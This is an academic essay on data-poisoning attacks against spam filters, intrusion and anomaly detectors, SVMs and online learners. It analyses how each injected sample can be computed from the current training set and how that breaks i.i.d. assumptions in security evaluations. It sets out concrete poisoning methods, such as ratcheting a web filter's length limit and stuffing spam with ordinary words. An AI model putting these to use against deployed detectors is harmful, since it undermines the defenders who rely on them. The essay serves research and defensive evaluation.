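# Poisoning attacks that choose each injected sample from the current training set

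## Poisoning by injected data and the independence assumption

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds samples to that data so that the trained system makes errors that benefit her. Spam filters and network intrusion detectors were early targets because they retrain on incoming traffic, which anyone can send. The attacker can write all her samples in advance, or she can add them one at a time, computing each from the current state of the training data or the trained model. In the second case, her samples depend on one another and on the data around them, whereas the usual methods for predicting how well a trained system will perform assume that samples are independent.

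### Training sets, test sets and learners

A learner is a procedure that turns examples into a rule, or model, for judging new cases. The examples form its training set: pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ in which $x_i$ is a list of measured features and $y_i$ a label. In a spam filter the features might record which words occur in a message, with the label "spam" or "legitimate". For network traffic, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, describe each packet by 256 numbers, the frequencies of the possible byte values in its contents. Out of a class $F$ of candidate rules, a typical learner picks the one with the smallest total loss on the training set $S$:

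$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $f(x_i)$ when the right answer is $y_i$. Some learners do without labels. An anomaly detector takes in traffic that its operators presume to be normal, builds a model of it, and raises an alarm at anything that lies too far away. In either case the designer keeps some labelled samples out of training, the test set, and counts the finished model's errors on those.

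The order of training samples doesn't affect a batch learner, which trains on the whole set at once, but it can affect an online learner, which updates after each new sample. Many working systems fall in between. If a detector retrains every Monday on the past week's traffic, the order of packets within the week doesn't matter, but last Monday's model may determine which of this week's packets are classified as normal and added to the next training set. Operators accept this dependence because normal traffic changes with the time of day or the applications in use, and a model that was never retrained would become outdated.

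### Attacks on training and attacks on the finished model

An attacker can exploit retraining by influencing the training data to change what the model learns. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, named such attacks causative. They are now mostly called poisoning, as in the survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes that the finished model already makes. For example, a spammer might misspell a suspicious word or pad her message with innocent ones. When Biggio and colleagues simulated a spammer who knew the filter's weights, every spam message in the test set got through once she could change between 30 and 50 words in each, depending on the filter.

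The same taxonomy separates attacks by the damage they do. An integrity violation is a false negative, in which the system lets something harmful through. An availability violation makes the system unusable, usually by making it block so much legitimate traffic that the owner switches it off. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) works through both for a spam filter that retrains on new mail.

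For the integrity case, suppose the spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" A few days earlier, she sends a harmless message built from the same words: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two. If it trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the spam through. The attack fails if the filter has not retrained before the spam is sent, and it works less well for words that are already strong signs of spam.

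To attack availability, the attacker does the reverse and sends obvious spam stuffed with ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to discard legitimate email. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) found that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless this way. The attacker needed to know hardly anything about the victim, and one version of the attack just used a dictionary of the victim's language.

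Damage to integrity or availability can be targeted at one message or one intrusion, or it can be indiscriminate. Later classifications have added other goals, such as extracting private information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved in March 2025, also lists the misuse of generative systems. Integrity and availability are enough to classify the attacks discussed below.

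### An attacker who can only append

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe the attacker's access in terms of file permissions. She has "append" permission on the training data, so she can send new data and hope that the learner takes it in, but she lacks "write" permission and cannot alter or delete what the learner already holds. This fits a web server whose stored data are secure but whose incoming requests come from strangers.

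Not every poisoning attack injects new samples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes inserting new samples from altering existing ones, and illustrates alteration with a detector that measures traffic volume on the links of a backbone network. Each data point is a slice of time to which many senders contribute, so the attacker cannot insert a slice of her own and can only add traffic to all of them. Even so, extra traffic that raised average link volumes by 10% increased the share of her later attacks that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%. An append-only attacker, by contrast, can choose a few samples freely but cannot change the rest.

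The share of the training set that the attacker controls is a parameter of the analysis. If she controlled all of it, there would be little left to learn from, so most studies measure how much damage she can do with a given share. Biggio and colleagues vary the share from zero to one half because they consider control of a majority unrealistic. Other limits come from the application. Where people label the training data by hand, the attacker may not get to choose her labels. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker who sends packets does not fully control their timing or order of arrival. This matters little if she prepared all her samples in advance, but it is a problem if she computed her fifth sample on the assumption that the first four were already in the training set.

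The attacker may also know the learning algorithm, and even its current state. The usual defence of this seemingly generous assumption is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret, because secrets get out. Assuming that she knows the algorithm is hardly controversial; the source code of SpamBayes, for example, was public. Access to the training data is harder to justify. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, give the attacker the learner's training set. They concede that this is generally unrealistic, though she could often collect a substitute set from the same source. Kloft and Laskov consider it more realistic for anomaly detectors, because anyone who can listen to the protected application's traffic obtains roughly the data on which the detector trained,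 and can rebuild the model from those data and the algorithm. They therefore assume that she knows the model precisely throughout the attack.

The other reason to assume full knowledge is caution. An analyst who overestimates the attacker may spend too much on defence, while one who underestimates her may deploy a system that fails. Assuming full knowledge is meant to give a worst case, and a system that withstands the worst case also withstands weaker attackers. Huang and colleagues accept this principle but warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic to be useful. The analysis can also be too optimistic, because the result is a worst case only if the simulated attacker makes the best use of what she knows. An attacker who sees the training set after every injection but takes her samples from a list fixed in advance may do much less damage than the worst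 case.

### What "i.i.d." means and what it supports

Write $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ for a sample together with its label. The samples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are independent and identically distributed, i.i.d. for short, if their joint probability density is a product of identical factors:

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{\mathcal D}(z_i).$$

The density $p_{\mathcal D}$ is unknown, but it is the same for every sample. Any joint density factors as $p(z_1)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\cdots p(z_n \mid z_1, \dots, z_{n-1})$, in which each sample's distribution may depend on the samples before it. Under the i.i.d. assumption, $z_i$ comes from $p_{\mathcal D}$ regardless of the first $i-1$ samples.

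When samples are independent and identically distributed, an average over many of them is likely to be close to its expected value. Suppose a quantity $g(z)$ has expected value $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For instance, $g(z)$ could be 1 if a given filter misclassifies the message $z$ and 0 if it does not. The average of $g$ over $n$ samples has expected value $\mu$ because the samples are identically distributed. Because they are also independent, the covariances between different samples are zero and the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. This is the simplest form of the law of large numbers. A filter with a true error rate of 2% will typically show an error rate within about 0.14 percentage points of 2% on 10,000 test messages, and within about 1.4 percentage points on 100. The calculation requires $g$ to be fixed before sampling. It does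 not apply to a model's errors on its own training set, because the learner chose the model to make those errors few, so designers keep a separate test set.

The designer can also use old data in place of new data. In $k$-fold cross-validation, the designer splits the collected data into $k$ parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. Bootstrapping builds new training sets by drawing $n$ samples with replacement from the original $n$. Some samples then appear several times, and about 37% of a large set do not appear at all and can be used for testing. Both methods treat each subset as a fresh, smaller draw from the same source. To predict performance in use from the result, the designer must also assume that future data will follow $p_{\mathcal D}$, an assumption known as stationarity.

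Attackers can easily break stationarity, and early work on secure learning concentrated on that. Barreno and colleagues called learning under a broken stationarity assumption the crux of the problem. Biggio and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on 20,000 legitimate packets and compared two settings of a parameter that controls how closely the model fits individual training samples. The close-fitting setting did slightly better on clean data, so a designer relying on ordinary tests would have chosen it. When they added attack samples that imitated known intrusions, the close-fitting detector fell behind the smoother one once those samples made up only about 1% of the training set. The smoother detector's performance hardly changed until they exceeded 30%.

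In that experiment, however, the attack samples came from a fixed pool. The researchers drew with replacement from 205 malicious samples, up to 20,000 times, so at the highest dose each sample appeared about a hundred times on average. The choice of each sample did not depend on the data already in the detector's training set. The training data no longer followed $p_{\mathcal D}$, but the attack samples were still independent draws from one distribution, so a simulation could generate them in any order.

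### Where the question comes from

The same paper briefly discusses attacks that violate the independence assumption. Biggio and colleagues note that some attackers add samples one at a time because each sample depends on the current training set. They call this "a non-i.i.d. sampling of the attack distribution." The remark appears in their explanation of how to build training sets for a security evaluation, which tests a model under simulated attacks before deployment. To account for these attacks, they change the order in which the simulation generates its samples.

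They cite three cases: the attack on a simple anomaly detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006; Kloft and Laskov's 2010 conference paper, which their 2012 article extends; and the work of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on support vector machines. The third case seems at odds with a footnote in which Huang and colleagues state that an attacker needs no adaptive procedure against a learner that trains once, in a batch, unless the underlying data distribution is itself shifting. Support vector machines are batch learners, and if the order of samples makes no difference to the learner, it is not obvious what an attacker gains by choosing them in sequence.

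Existing theory of learning from dependent data does not settle the matter either. Kloft and Laskov note that such work still assumes that a random process generates the data, whereas an attacker looks for the specific change that does the most harm. The 2014 remark therefore leaves much open about how computing each injected sample from the data already collected affects the training data, the attacker's power and the measurement of that power.

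## What it means for an attack sample to depend on the current training set

Biggio and colleagues write that in these attacks each attack sample is "a function of the current training set", and the phrase translates almost directly into a definition. Let $D_0$ be the clean training set before the attack begins. At step $t$ the attacker computes

$$x_t = f(D_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ stands for the whole attack sample, including its label if it has one. She injects it, and the training set becomes

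$$D_t = D_{t-1} \cup \{x_t\} \cup C_t.$$

$C_t$ contains the clean samples that arrive in the same step, and may be empty. Repeated samples count separately. If the learner has limited memory and discards old samples, $D_t$ contains only those it still holds. The attack is sequential if the rule $f$ chooses different samples for at least some different training sets. Without this condition, the formula would also cover an attacker who always sends the same prepared sample.

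Suppose a web server's filter stores the lengths $D$ of the last three requests it accepted, and accepts a new request if it is at most 10 characters longer than the longest of the three. The filter now holds 100, 95 and 98, oldest first, so its limit is 110. An attacker wants it to accept a harmful request of 150 characters. Her rule is to send a harmless request whose length is exactly the limit, $f(D) = \max D + 10$. If nobody else is using the server, she sends requests of 110, 120, 130 and 140 characters, which raises the limit to 150.

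### Three other ways to choose the samples

In a fixed-distribution attack, the attacker draws every $x_t$ independently from one distribution chosen in advance. Against the filter, she might pick random lengths between 100 and 150, many of them too long for the filter to accept. Biggio and colleagues simulated this type of attack in their intrusion-detection experiment, with its pool of 205 malicious samples. Their attacker wants packets with the same byte frequencies as a real intrusion. She can make them by shuffling the bytes of an intrusive packet, which destroys its function but leaves the frequencies unchanged.

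A joint attack optimises all $m$ samples together before any of them goes in:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_m) = \arg\max_{x_1, \dots, x_m} J(D_0 \cup \{x_1, \dots, x_m\}),$$

where $J$ measures the damage to the trained model. Take a spam filter that ignores any word occurring in fewer than two training messages. One attack message with a new word in it has no effect, but two messages with the same new word do. An attacker who optimises the pair will find this. A greedy attacker, who looks only for the largest immediate gain, sees no reason to send the first message. In a joint attack the samples depend on one another in both directions, the first on the last as much as the last on the first.

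*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) calls an attacker "clairvoyant" if she acts in sequence but knows all the future data. In the notation above, $x_t$ may then depend on $C_t, C_{t+1}$ and everything later, as well as on $D_{t-1}$. A clairvoyant attacker of the web filter might know that three ordinary requests will arrive just after her first one and push it out of the filter's memory, so she waits for a quiet spell. The attacker in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) is also clairvoyant, since she knows the whole stream of training examples and their order. She may change at most $K$ of them. The learner takes one small corrective step after each example, so a change at one position affects every later model, and she can account for all of those effects. In both papers the attacker alters samples as they arrive instead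 of adding her own, which requires more access than an append-only attacker has, but the distinction between knowing the past and knowing the future is the same.

Much of the literature calls sequential attacks "adaptive", but the word has several meanings. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines an attacker as adaptive if she uses a record of the victim's past interactions and non-adaptive if she does not, which is close to the sense needed here. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), an adaptive attack is instead one that takes account of a known defence. For instance, if the learner crops and flips its training images, the attacker includes cropped and flipped copies when she designs her samples. She can do that without looking at the current training set, and can inject the whole batch at once.

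### Model or data, clean samples or attack samples

Sometimes the attacker needs only the current model to compute her next sample. For example, knowing the filter's limit is enough to follow the rule "send a request at the limit". She can't predict from the limit alone how an ordinary request will change it, because that depends on which stored length the request pushes out. If the filter holds 100, 95 and 98, oldest first, a request of 90 characters pushes out the 100 and lowers the limit from 110 to 108. If it holds 95, 98 and 100, the same request pushes out the 95 and the limit stays at 110. Similarly, to predict how a new number will change a learner's mean, the attacker needs the current mean and the count, but not the individual numbers. Adding 105 to ten numbers with a mean of 50 moves the mean to 55, while adding it to a thousand numbers with the same mean moves it by about 0.05.

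Kloft and Laskov give examples of both kinds. Their detector accepts a point if it lies close enough to the centre of the stored data, and it keeps a fixed number of points, so it must remove something whenever it adds a point. Under the "average-out" rule, the learner subtracts a share of the current centre instead of any particular point. It can then discard the individual points, and an attacker who knows the centre and the acceptance radius can compute her best next sample. The "nearest-out" rule removes the stored point closest to the new one. The attacker's sample now determines which point is removed, and she wants to remove one that keeps the centre from moving towards her target. To choose her sample, she needs to know the stored points as well as the centre. For each stored point, she finds the best position within the radius at which a new sample would replace it, and then she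 chooses the best of these positions.

The attacker may not need to know everything the learner must store, however. Kloft and Laskov also consider removing the oldest point or a random one. Both rules require the learner to store every point, but the attacker's sample does not affect which point is removed. Her best single step is therefore the same as under average-out, and she can again compute it from the centre and radius alone.

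The current training set contains both clean samples and earlier attack samples, and a rule may use only one of the two kinds. Biggio and colleagues mention attack simulations that modify each malicious sample in the collected data in a fixed way. Each resulting attack sample depends on a clean sample (one the attacker had not yet modified) but not on any other attack sample. The simulation can produce at most one distinct attack sample per malicious sample, in any order. A spammer who knows nothing about the clean mail might instead go through a dictionary and avoid words she has used before, so her tenth message depends only on the previous nine. The rule for the web filter uses both kinds of sample because it adds 10 to the longest stored length, whoever sent that request.

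*Chameleon* (2023) contains a borderline case. The attacker wants to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and she poisons the data to make the model's answers more revealing. Every attack sample is the same record with the same wrong label, so only the decision to add another copy depends on the earlier samples. The attacker starts with no copies, trains several models of her own on data from the same source, checks how confidently they classify the record, and adds copies until they get it wrong. This fits the definition if $f$ may also return "nothing". Since these attack samples are identical, looking for differences between samples would be a poor test for dependence.

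### Private simulation and live response

The *Chameleon* attacker chooses her samples without observing the real learner. She trains substitutes, known as shadow models, and each copy she adds depends on how the earlier copies affected these models. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) describes a similar attack. The attacker starts with the clean training set and a target model she wants the victim to learn. She trains an intermediate model on the clean data plus the attack samples chosen so far, looks for the point where the losses of the intermediate and target models differ most, adds that point, and trains again. The victim may receive the finished set of attack samples all at once and in any order.

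Both attacks are sequential in computation, meaning the attacker computes each sample from a training set that includes the earlier ones. This training set is on the attacker's own machine. An attack is sequential in information if the attacker observes something about the real learner after one injection and uses it to choose the next. Much of the confusion about sequential poisoning comes from treating these two properties as one.

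The attacker can also compute samples in a different order from the one in which the learner receives them. In Wang and Chaudhuri's Incremental Attack, the attacker repeatedly finds the example in the stream where a small change would help her most and adjusts it, so she may revise the four-hundredth example before the third. Each adjustment depends on the stream as the previous adjustments left it, but the learner sees only the final stream, in order.

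Suppose that the learner is deterministic, the attacker knows $D_0$ and the algorithm, every sample she sends enters the training set, and no clean samples arrive during the attack. Then she can compute the first sample, $x_1 = f(D_0)$, and the resulting training set, $D_1 = D_0 \cup \{x_1\}$. She can then compute $x_2 = f(D_1)$, $D_2$, and so on. She can therefore work out the whole sequence before sending anything, and watching the learner gives her no new information.

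The attack is still sequential by the definition, because a different $D_1$ would have led to a different $x_2$, even though no other $D_1$ can occur. Against the web filter with no other users, the attacker can work out 110, 120, 130 and 140 before sending anything. In this case, no responsive attacker can do better than the best prepared list, because whatever she sends is a list that someone could have prepared. A joint attacker with unlimited computing power would find the best list.

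This mostly reconciles the two claims that seemed to conflict. Huang and colleagues see no need for an adaptive procedure against a batch learner, and they are right that the attacker gains no information from such a learner between injections. Biggio and colleagues count the attack on support vector machines as sequential, which correctly describes how the samples are computed. An attacker may have good reasons to compute them in sequence anyway, for instance because optimising a hundred samples together is too hard.

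### When unknown samples arrive in between

A prepared list of samples and a rule that responds to the current training set begin to differ once something happens that the attacker could not have predicted. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the learner's update is deterministic, so all the randomness in its next state, as the attacker sees it, comes from the next clean sample. In Kloft and Laskov's model, each new point comes at random from either the attacker or ordinary traffic, and the attack is a function of the learner's current state.

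In the web filter example, the attacker has sent her first request, of 110 characters, and the filter holds requests of 95, 98 and 110 characters. Three ordinary requests of 97, 94 and 99 characters then replace them, and the limit falls to 109. The filter rejects the next request on the prepared list, which has 120 characters. It also rejects the ones with 130 and 140, because each would be accepted only if the previous one were still in memory. The responsive attacker sees the new limit, sends a request of 109 characters, and continues from there.

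The attacker could prepare a more cautious list. Suppose either the three ordinary requests arrive or nothing does, each with probability one half, and she wants the longest stored request to be as long as possible after her second injection.

- If her list says 120, the longest stored request is 120 when nothing arrived. When the ordinary requests did arrive, the filter rejects hers and the longest is 99. The average is 109.5.
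- If her list says 109, the filter accepts it in either case. The longest stored request is 110 when nothing arrived (her first one) and 109 otherwise, which again averages 109.5. No other length does better.
- If she looks first, she sends 120 or 109 as appropriate and averages 114.5.

The general statement is an inequality. Let $C$ be the clean samples that arrive before her next injection and $J(x, C)$ the benefit to her of sending $x$ after them. Then

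$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_x J(x, C)\right] \;\ge\; \max_x \mathbb{E}\left[J(x, C)\right].$$

The attacker chooses $x$ after seeing $C$ on the left side, and before seeing it on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because an attacker who has seen $C$ can ignore it. The two sides are equal if a single $x$ is best for every $C$ that can occur, and the more the best choice varies with $C$, the more the attacker loses by preparing a list in advance. Clean arrivals therefore don't make feedback valuable unless they change the best choice. If the learner stored so much data that a few ordinary requests hardly moved its limit, a prepared list would do almost as well as a rule that chooses $x$ from $C$.

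As with random arrivals, the attacker can predict only a range of outcomes if the learner removes stored points at random or shuffles its data in a way she can't reproduce. A clairvoyant attacker, who knows every future clean sample, can again compute everything beforehand if the learner is deterministic. This is why Wang and Chaudhuri can treat an attack on an online learner as one optimisation problem over a complete stream.

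An attacker can prepare before the attack and still respond to the learner's current state if she prepares a rule instead of a fixed list of samples. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses data collected before the attack to train a policy, a function from the learner's current model and the incoming sample to her next action. During the attack she only evaluates this function. Their other attacker plans a list of future actions, carries out the first, observes the new state and plans again. She is also responsive, because she makes a new list before each action.

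*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows how much faster an attack can work when the attacker tracks what the learner has learned so far. It studies a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The attacker falsifies those rewards. The paper compares two attackers, both of which react to what the learner does. The non-adaptive attacker changes the reward according to the learner's situation, its action and the situation that follows. The adaptive attacker also uses the learner's current estimates of how good each action is. Under certain conditions, the adaptive attacker can impose her chosen behaviour in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of possible situations. For the non-adaptive attacker, the number of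 steps grows exponentially, because she may have to wait for the learner to reach every situation by random exploration, while the adaptive attacker steers it to the ones she cares about.

The fast attack must be allowed to make larger changes to the rewards, and it works only if the attacker cares about a small number of situations. Attack samples in a training set also don't steer a learner in this way. But the result does show that a rule that responds to the learner's actions may still miss most of the benefit of responding to what the learner has learned.

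### What the attacker has to know

Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's possible knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters, and any feedback from the model, such as the labels it gives to samples she submits. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) has the same list without feedback. This makes sense because its attacker prepares her samples offline and decides only how many to inject and whether to inject them at the start of training or at a later update. The table shows what each attack requires at full strength against a deterministic learner.

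| Attack | Data | Algorithm | Learner's state | Feedback during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-distribution | None of the learner's | Features and type of method | None | None |
| Joint | Starting training set | Full | Starting state | None |
| Sequential, simulated privately | Starting training set | Full | Starting state | None |
| Sequential, responsive | From nothing beyond the model to every stored sample, depending on the rule | Full | Current state at every step | Yes |
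| Clairvoyant | Starting training set and all later clean samples, in order | Full | Starting state | None |

An attacker who knows less can often still carry out a weaker attack. The attacker in the intrusion-detection experiment knew the features and the type of classifier, but had no training data, parameters or feedback. The *Chameleon* attacker draws her own data from the distribution behind the victim's training set, and trains several shadow models instead of one so that the real model is more likely to react as they do. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies a responsive attacker who is among the least informed, observing only the interaction between a series of learners and their environment.

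Which attack is realistic depends mostly on how often the system retrains and what outsiders can see of it. If a developer scrapes training data from the public internet and trains on it once, strangers can contribute samples, and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as more plausible than a break-in to alter stored data. But the developer's model doesn't exist until data collection is over, so the attacker can't choose samples in response to it. She has to draw them from a fixed distribution or simulate the training privately, and the simulation's accuracy depends on how well her substitute data matches the rest of the training set.

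A detector that updates continually on network traffic suits the responsive attacker much better. She may learn something about the detector's current limit from each request she sends, and she can keep her own copy of the model up to date by listening to the traffic. Her copy will be less precise than Kloft and Laskov assume, since they say themselves that listening yields only approximately the same data. An approximate copy is probably good enough to locate a centre, because small errors average out, but it is less useful for attacking the nearest-out rule, where the right sample to inject depends on the exact positions of individual stored points.

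With weekly retraining, the attacker can respond to last Monday's model, but she must choose all of this week's samples before seeing how any of them affect the model. In practice she would simulate their effects during the week and adjust to the real model after each retraining. A defender who retrains less often gives her fewer chances to adjust.

The clairvoyant attacker is the least likely to exist in practice, since nobody can see future traffic. She is plausible where an operator runs an online algorithm over a stored archive, and the attacker has a copy of the archive and knows the order of processing. Wang and Chaudhuri's "semi-online" setting, in which the operator uses only the final model, could describe such a system. For a detector on live traffic, clairvoyance is better understood as a benchmark, as Zhang, Zhu and Lessard use it. The clairvoyant attacker has strictly more information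 than a realistic one, so her result limits what the realistic one could achieve.

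## How sequential injection breaks independent and identical sampling

The rule $x_t = f(D_{t-1})$ determines the joint distribution of the attack samples. Suppose that no clean samples arrive during the attack. Given the clean training set $D_0$, a sequence of $m$ attack samples then has the probability density

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_m \mid D_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(x_t \mid D_{t-1}), \qquad D_{t-1} = D_0 \cup \{x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\}.$$

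Each factor is the distribution of one attack sample given the training set at that moment. If the attacker follows a deterministic rule, the factor puts all its probability on the point $f(D_{t-1})$. It spreads over several points if she picks at random among equally good samples. Averaging the product over the possible clean sets $D_0$ removes the conditioning on $D_0$. If clean samples also arrive during the attack, the product gains a factor $p_{\mathcal D}$ for each of them, and $D_{t-1}$ includes them.

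In a fixed-distribution attack, the joint density is simply $\prod_t q(x_t)$, with the same $q$ for every $t$ and no reference to the training set. The main data model of Biggio and colleagues has this form. For each training sample, they draw a label $y$, then a true-or-false value for whether the attacker has manipulated the sample, and finally the features. The features in a class therefore follow a mixture,

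$$p(x \mid y) = \pi_y\, q(x \mid y) + (1 - \pi_y)\, p_{\mathcal D}(x \mid y),$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of the class that the attacker controls. Every sample comes from the same mixture, independently of the others, so the poisoned training set as a whole is still i.i.d. It just has the wrong distribution. The usual theory applies to it and correctly predicts how the learner will perform on more data poisoned in the same way. A sequential attack doesn't fit this model, because its counterpart of $q$ is $p(x_t \mid D_{t-1})$, which changes with every injection and differs from one clean set to another.

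### Three properties that can fail separately

Consider a learner that stores 100 clean numbers, drawn independently from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its centre is the mean of everything it holds. The attacker always sends the current centre plus 1, and the learner then recomputes the centre. If the clean numbers have mean $c_0$, the first attack sample is $c_0 + 1$. It moves the centre by 1/101, the next one moves it by 1/102, and so on, which gives

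$$x_t = c_0 + 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \frac{1}{100 + k}.$$

The only random quantity on the right-hand side is $c_0$. If it is 0.07, the attack begins with 1.070, 1.080, and 1.090, and if it is −0.12, the attack begins with 0.880, 0.890, and 0.900.

These samples aren't independent, since the first sample and the rule determine all the others. They aren't identically distributed either, because the first has expected value 1 and the twenty-fifth about 1.21, although both have the same standard deviation.

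The attack samples are also not exchangeable. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The attack samples always increase, so the reverse order has probability zero.

An attack can break one of these properties and keep another. If an attacker reads the model once and then sends $c_0 + 1$ twenty-five times, the samples are identically distributed and exchangeable but completely dependent. If the attacker instead sends requests of 110, 120 and 130 characters from a prepared list, each with a little independent random padding, the samples are independent but neither identically distributed nor exchangeable.

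I.i.d. samples are always exchangeable, but exchangeable samples need not be independent. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden quantity were first drawn at random and the samples were then drawn independently given that quantity. For the attacker who reads the model once, the hidden quantity is the clean centre.

Exchangeability is a property of the samples, so they don't become exchangeable just because a batch learner ignores their order. If the attacker shuffles the finished list at random, the samples become exchangeable and identically distributed. They are still dependent, because they all contain the same $c_0$.

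### What the dependence does to an average

The starting centre $c_0$ is the mean of 100 independent draws with standard deviation 1, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Each attack sample is $c_0$ plus a known number, so it also has standard deviation 0.1. The mean of the 25 attack samples is about $c_0 + 1.11$, and its standard deviation is also 0.1. If the 25 samples were independent with the same spread, their mean would have a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{25} = 0.02$.

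For $m$ samples with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the general formula is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr).$$

This variance is $\sigma^2/m$ when $\rho = 0$, but when $\rho = 1$, as in the example, it is $\sigma^2$ however large $m$ is, so averaging all the attack samples is no more precise than using one. The mean of 2,500 injected samples would still have standard deviation 0.1, while the formula for independent samples gives 0.002.

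A little randomness in the attacker's samples changes this only slightly. Suppose each sample misses her target by an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. Averaging 25 samples reduces the error's standard deviation to 0.02 but doesn't reduce the variation in their shared centre, so the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.102.

The original sequence is deterministic given the clean data, so an analyst who runs the attack a hundred times on one clean set gets the same 25 numbers every time. Constants are independent of one another, so the dependence appears only when the clean set varies between runs. In a security evaluation, error bars computed from repeated attacks on a single clean set leave out the variation between clean sets.

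### Clean samples

The attacker in the example reads the clean samples but doesn't change them, so they remain 100 independent draws from $p_{\mathcal D}$. Clean samples that arrive later are also independent draws from $p_{\mathcal D}$, as long as the attacker only adds data and the learner keeps whatever arrives. Biggio and colleagues assume in their model that samples the attacker hasn't manipulated still follow $p_{\mathcal D}$.

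However, the clean samples are not independent of the attack samples. Someone who sees a first attack sample of 1.07 knows that the clean numbers average 0.07, and could use that average to work out the hundredth clean number from the other 99. An analyst therefore can't treat the training set as two separate random samples, one clean and one malicious, as they could in a fixed-distribution attack.

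Clean samples lose their own independence once the learner rejects points using its current model. Kloft and Laskov analyse their detector both with and without such rejection. In their first model, each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and is otherwise an independent clean draw, and the learner accepts every clean point no matter how far it lies from the centre. They call this assumption somewhat unrealistic and drop it in their second model, where the learner accepts a clean point only if it lies within a radius $r$ of the current centre $c$. In one dimension, an accepted clean point then has the density

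$$p(z \mid \text{accepted}, c) = \frac{p_{\mathcal D}(z)}{\Pr(|Z - c| \le r)} \quad \text{for } |z - c| \le r,$$

and zero elsewhere, where $Z$ is a fresh clean draw.

Suppose the clean numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the radius is 2. While the centre is at 0, the learner rejects about 5% of clean numbers, equally on both sides, and the accepted ones average 0. When the attacker moves the centre to 0.5, the learner rejects about 7%, mostly on the low side, and the accepted ones average 0.12. With the centre at 1, it rejects 16% and the accepted ones average 0.28. The arriving clean traffic hasn't changed, but the clean part of the training set now depends on the attack, and its average has shifted in the attacker's direction. Kloft and Laskov's second model therefore includes a safeguard that restores a safe state if the learner rejects too many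 clean points.

Discarding old data can have a similar effect. If the learner drops its oldest point or a random one, the choice doesn't depend on the points' values, so the remaining clean points are still i.i.d. draws. Under the nearest-out rule, the attacker's samples determine which points the learner drops, so she partly selects which clean points remain.

### What martingale bounds still give

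The average of independent samples settles near a fixed expected value. A weaker statement holds when each sample depends on the past. Let $g(x)$ be any quantity between 0 and 1, and let $\mu_t = \mathbb{E}[g(x_t) \mid D_{t-1}]$ be its expected value for the next attack sample, given the current training set. The difference $g(x_t) - \mu_t$ has expected value zero whatever has happened before. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. A gambler's total winnings in a fair game are also a martingale, because her expected gain in each round is zero even if she changes her stakes based on earlier rounds.

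The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total can stray:

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\bigl(g(x_t) - \mu_t\bigr)\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For 10,000 samples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the probability is below 1 in 100,000. But the bound only limits how far chance can move the average of the $g(x_t)$ from the average of the $\mu_t$. The attacker chooses the $\mu_t$, and the bound doesn't restrict how she uses past samples to do so. If her rule is deterministic, $\mu_t$ is exactly $g(x_t)$, so the difference is always zero and the inequality gives no information.

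It becomes useful when the defender makes a random choice after the attacker commits to her sample. Suppose a learner can't store all its traffic and keeps each arriving item with probability $p$. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study this as a game with $n$ rounds. In each round, the attacker sends an item, the learner decides at random whether to keep it, and the attacker sees the outcome before choosing the next item. She wants the kept items to misrepresent the stream. She writes the entire stream, which is more than an append-only attacker can do, so any guarantee that holds in the game also covers a stream that mixes her items with clean ones.

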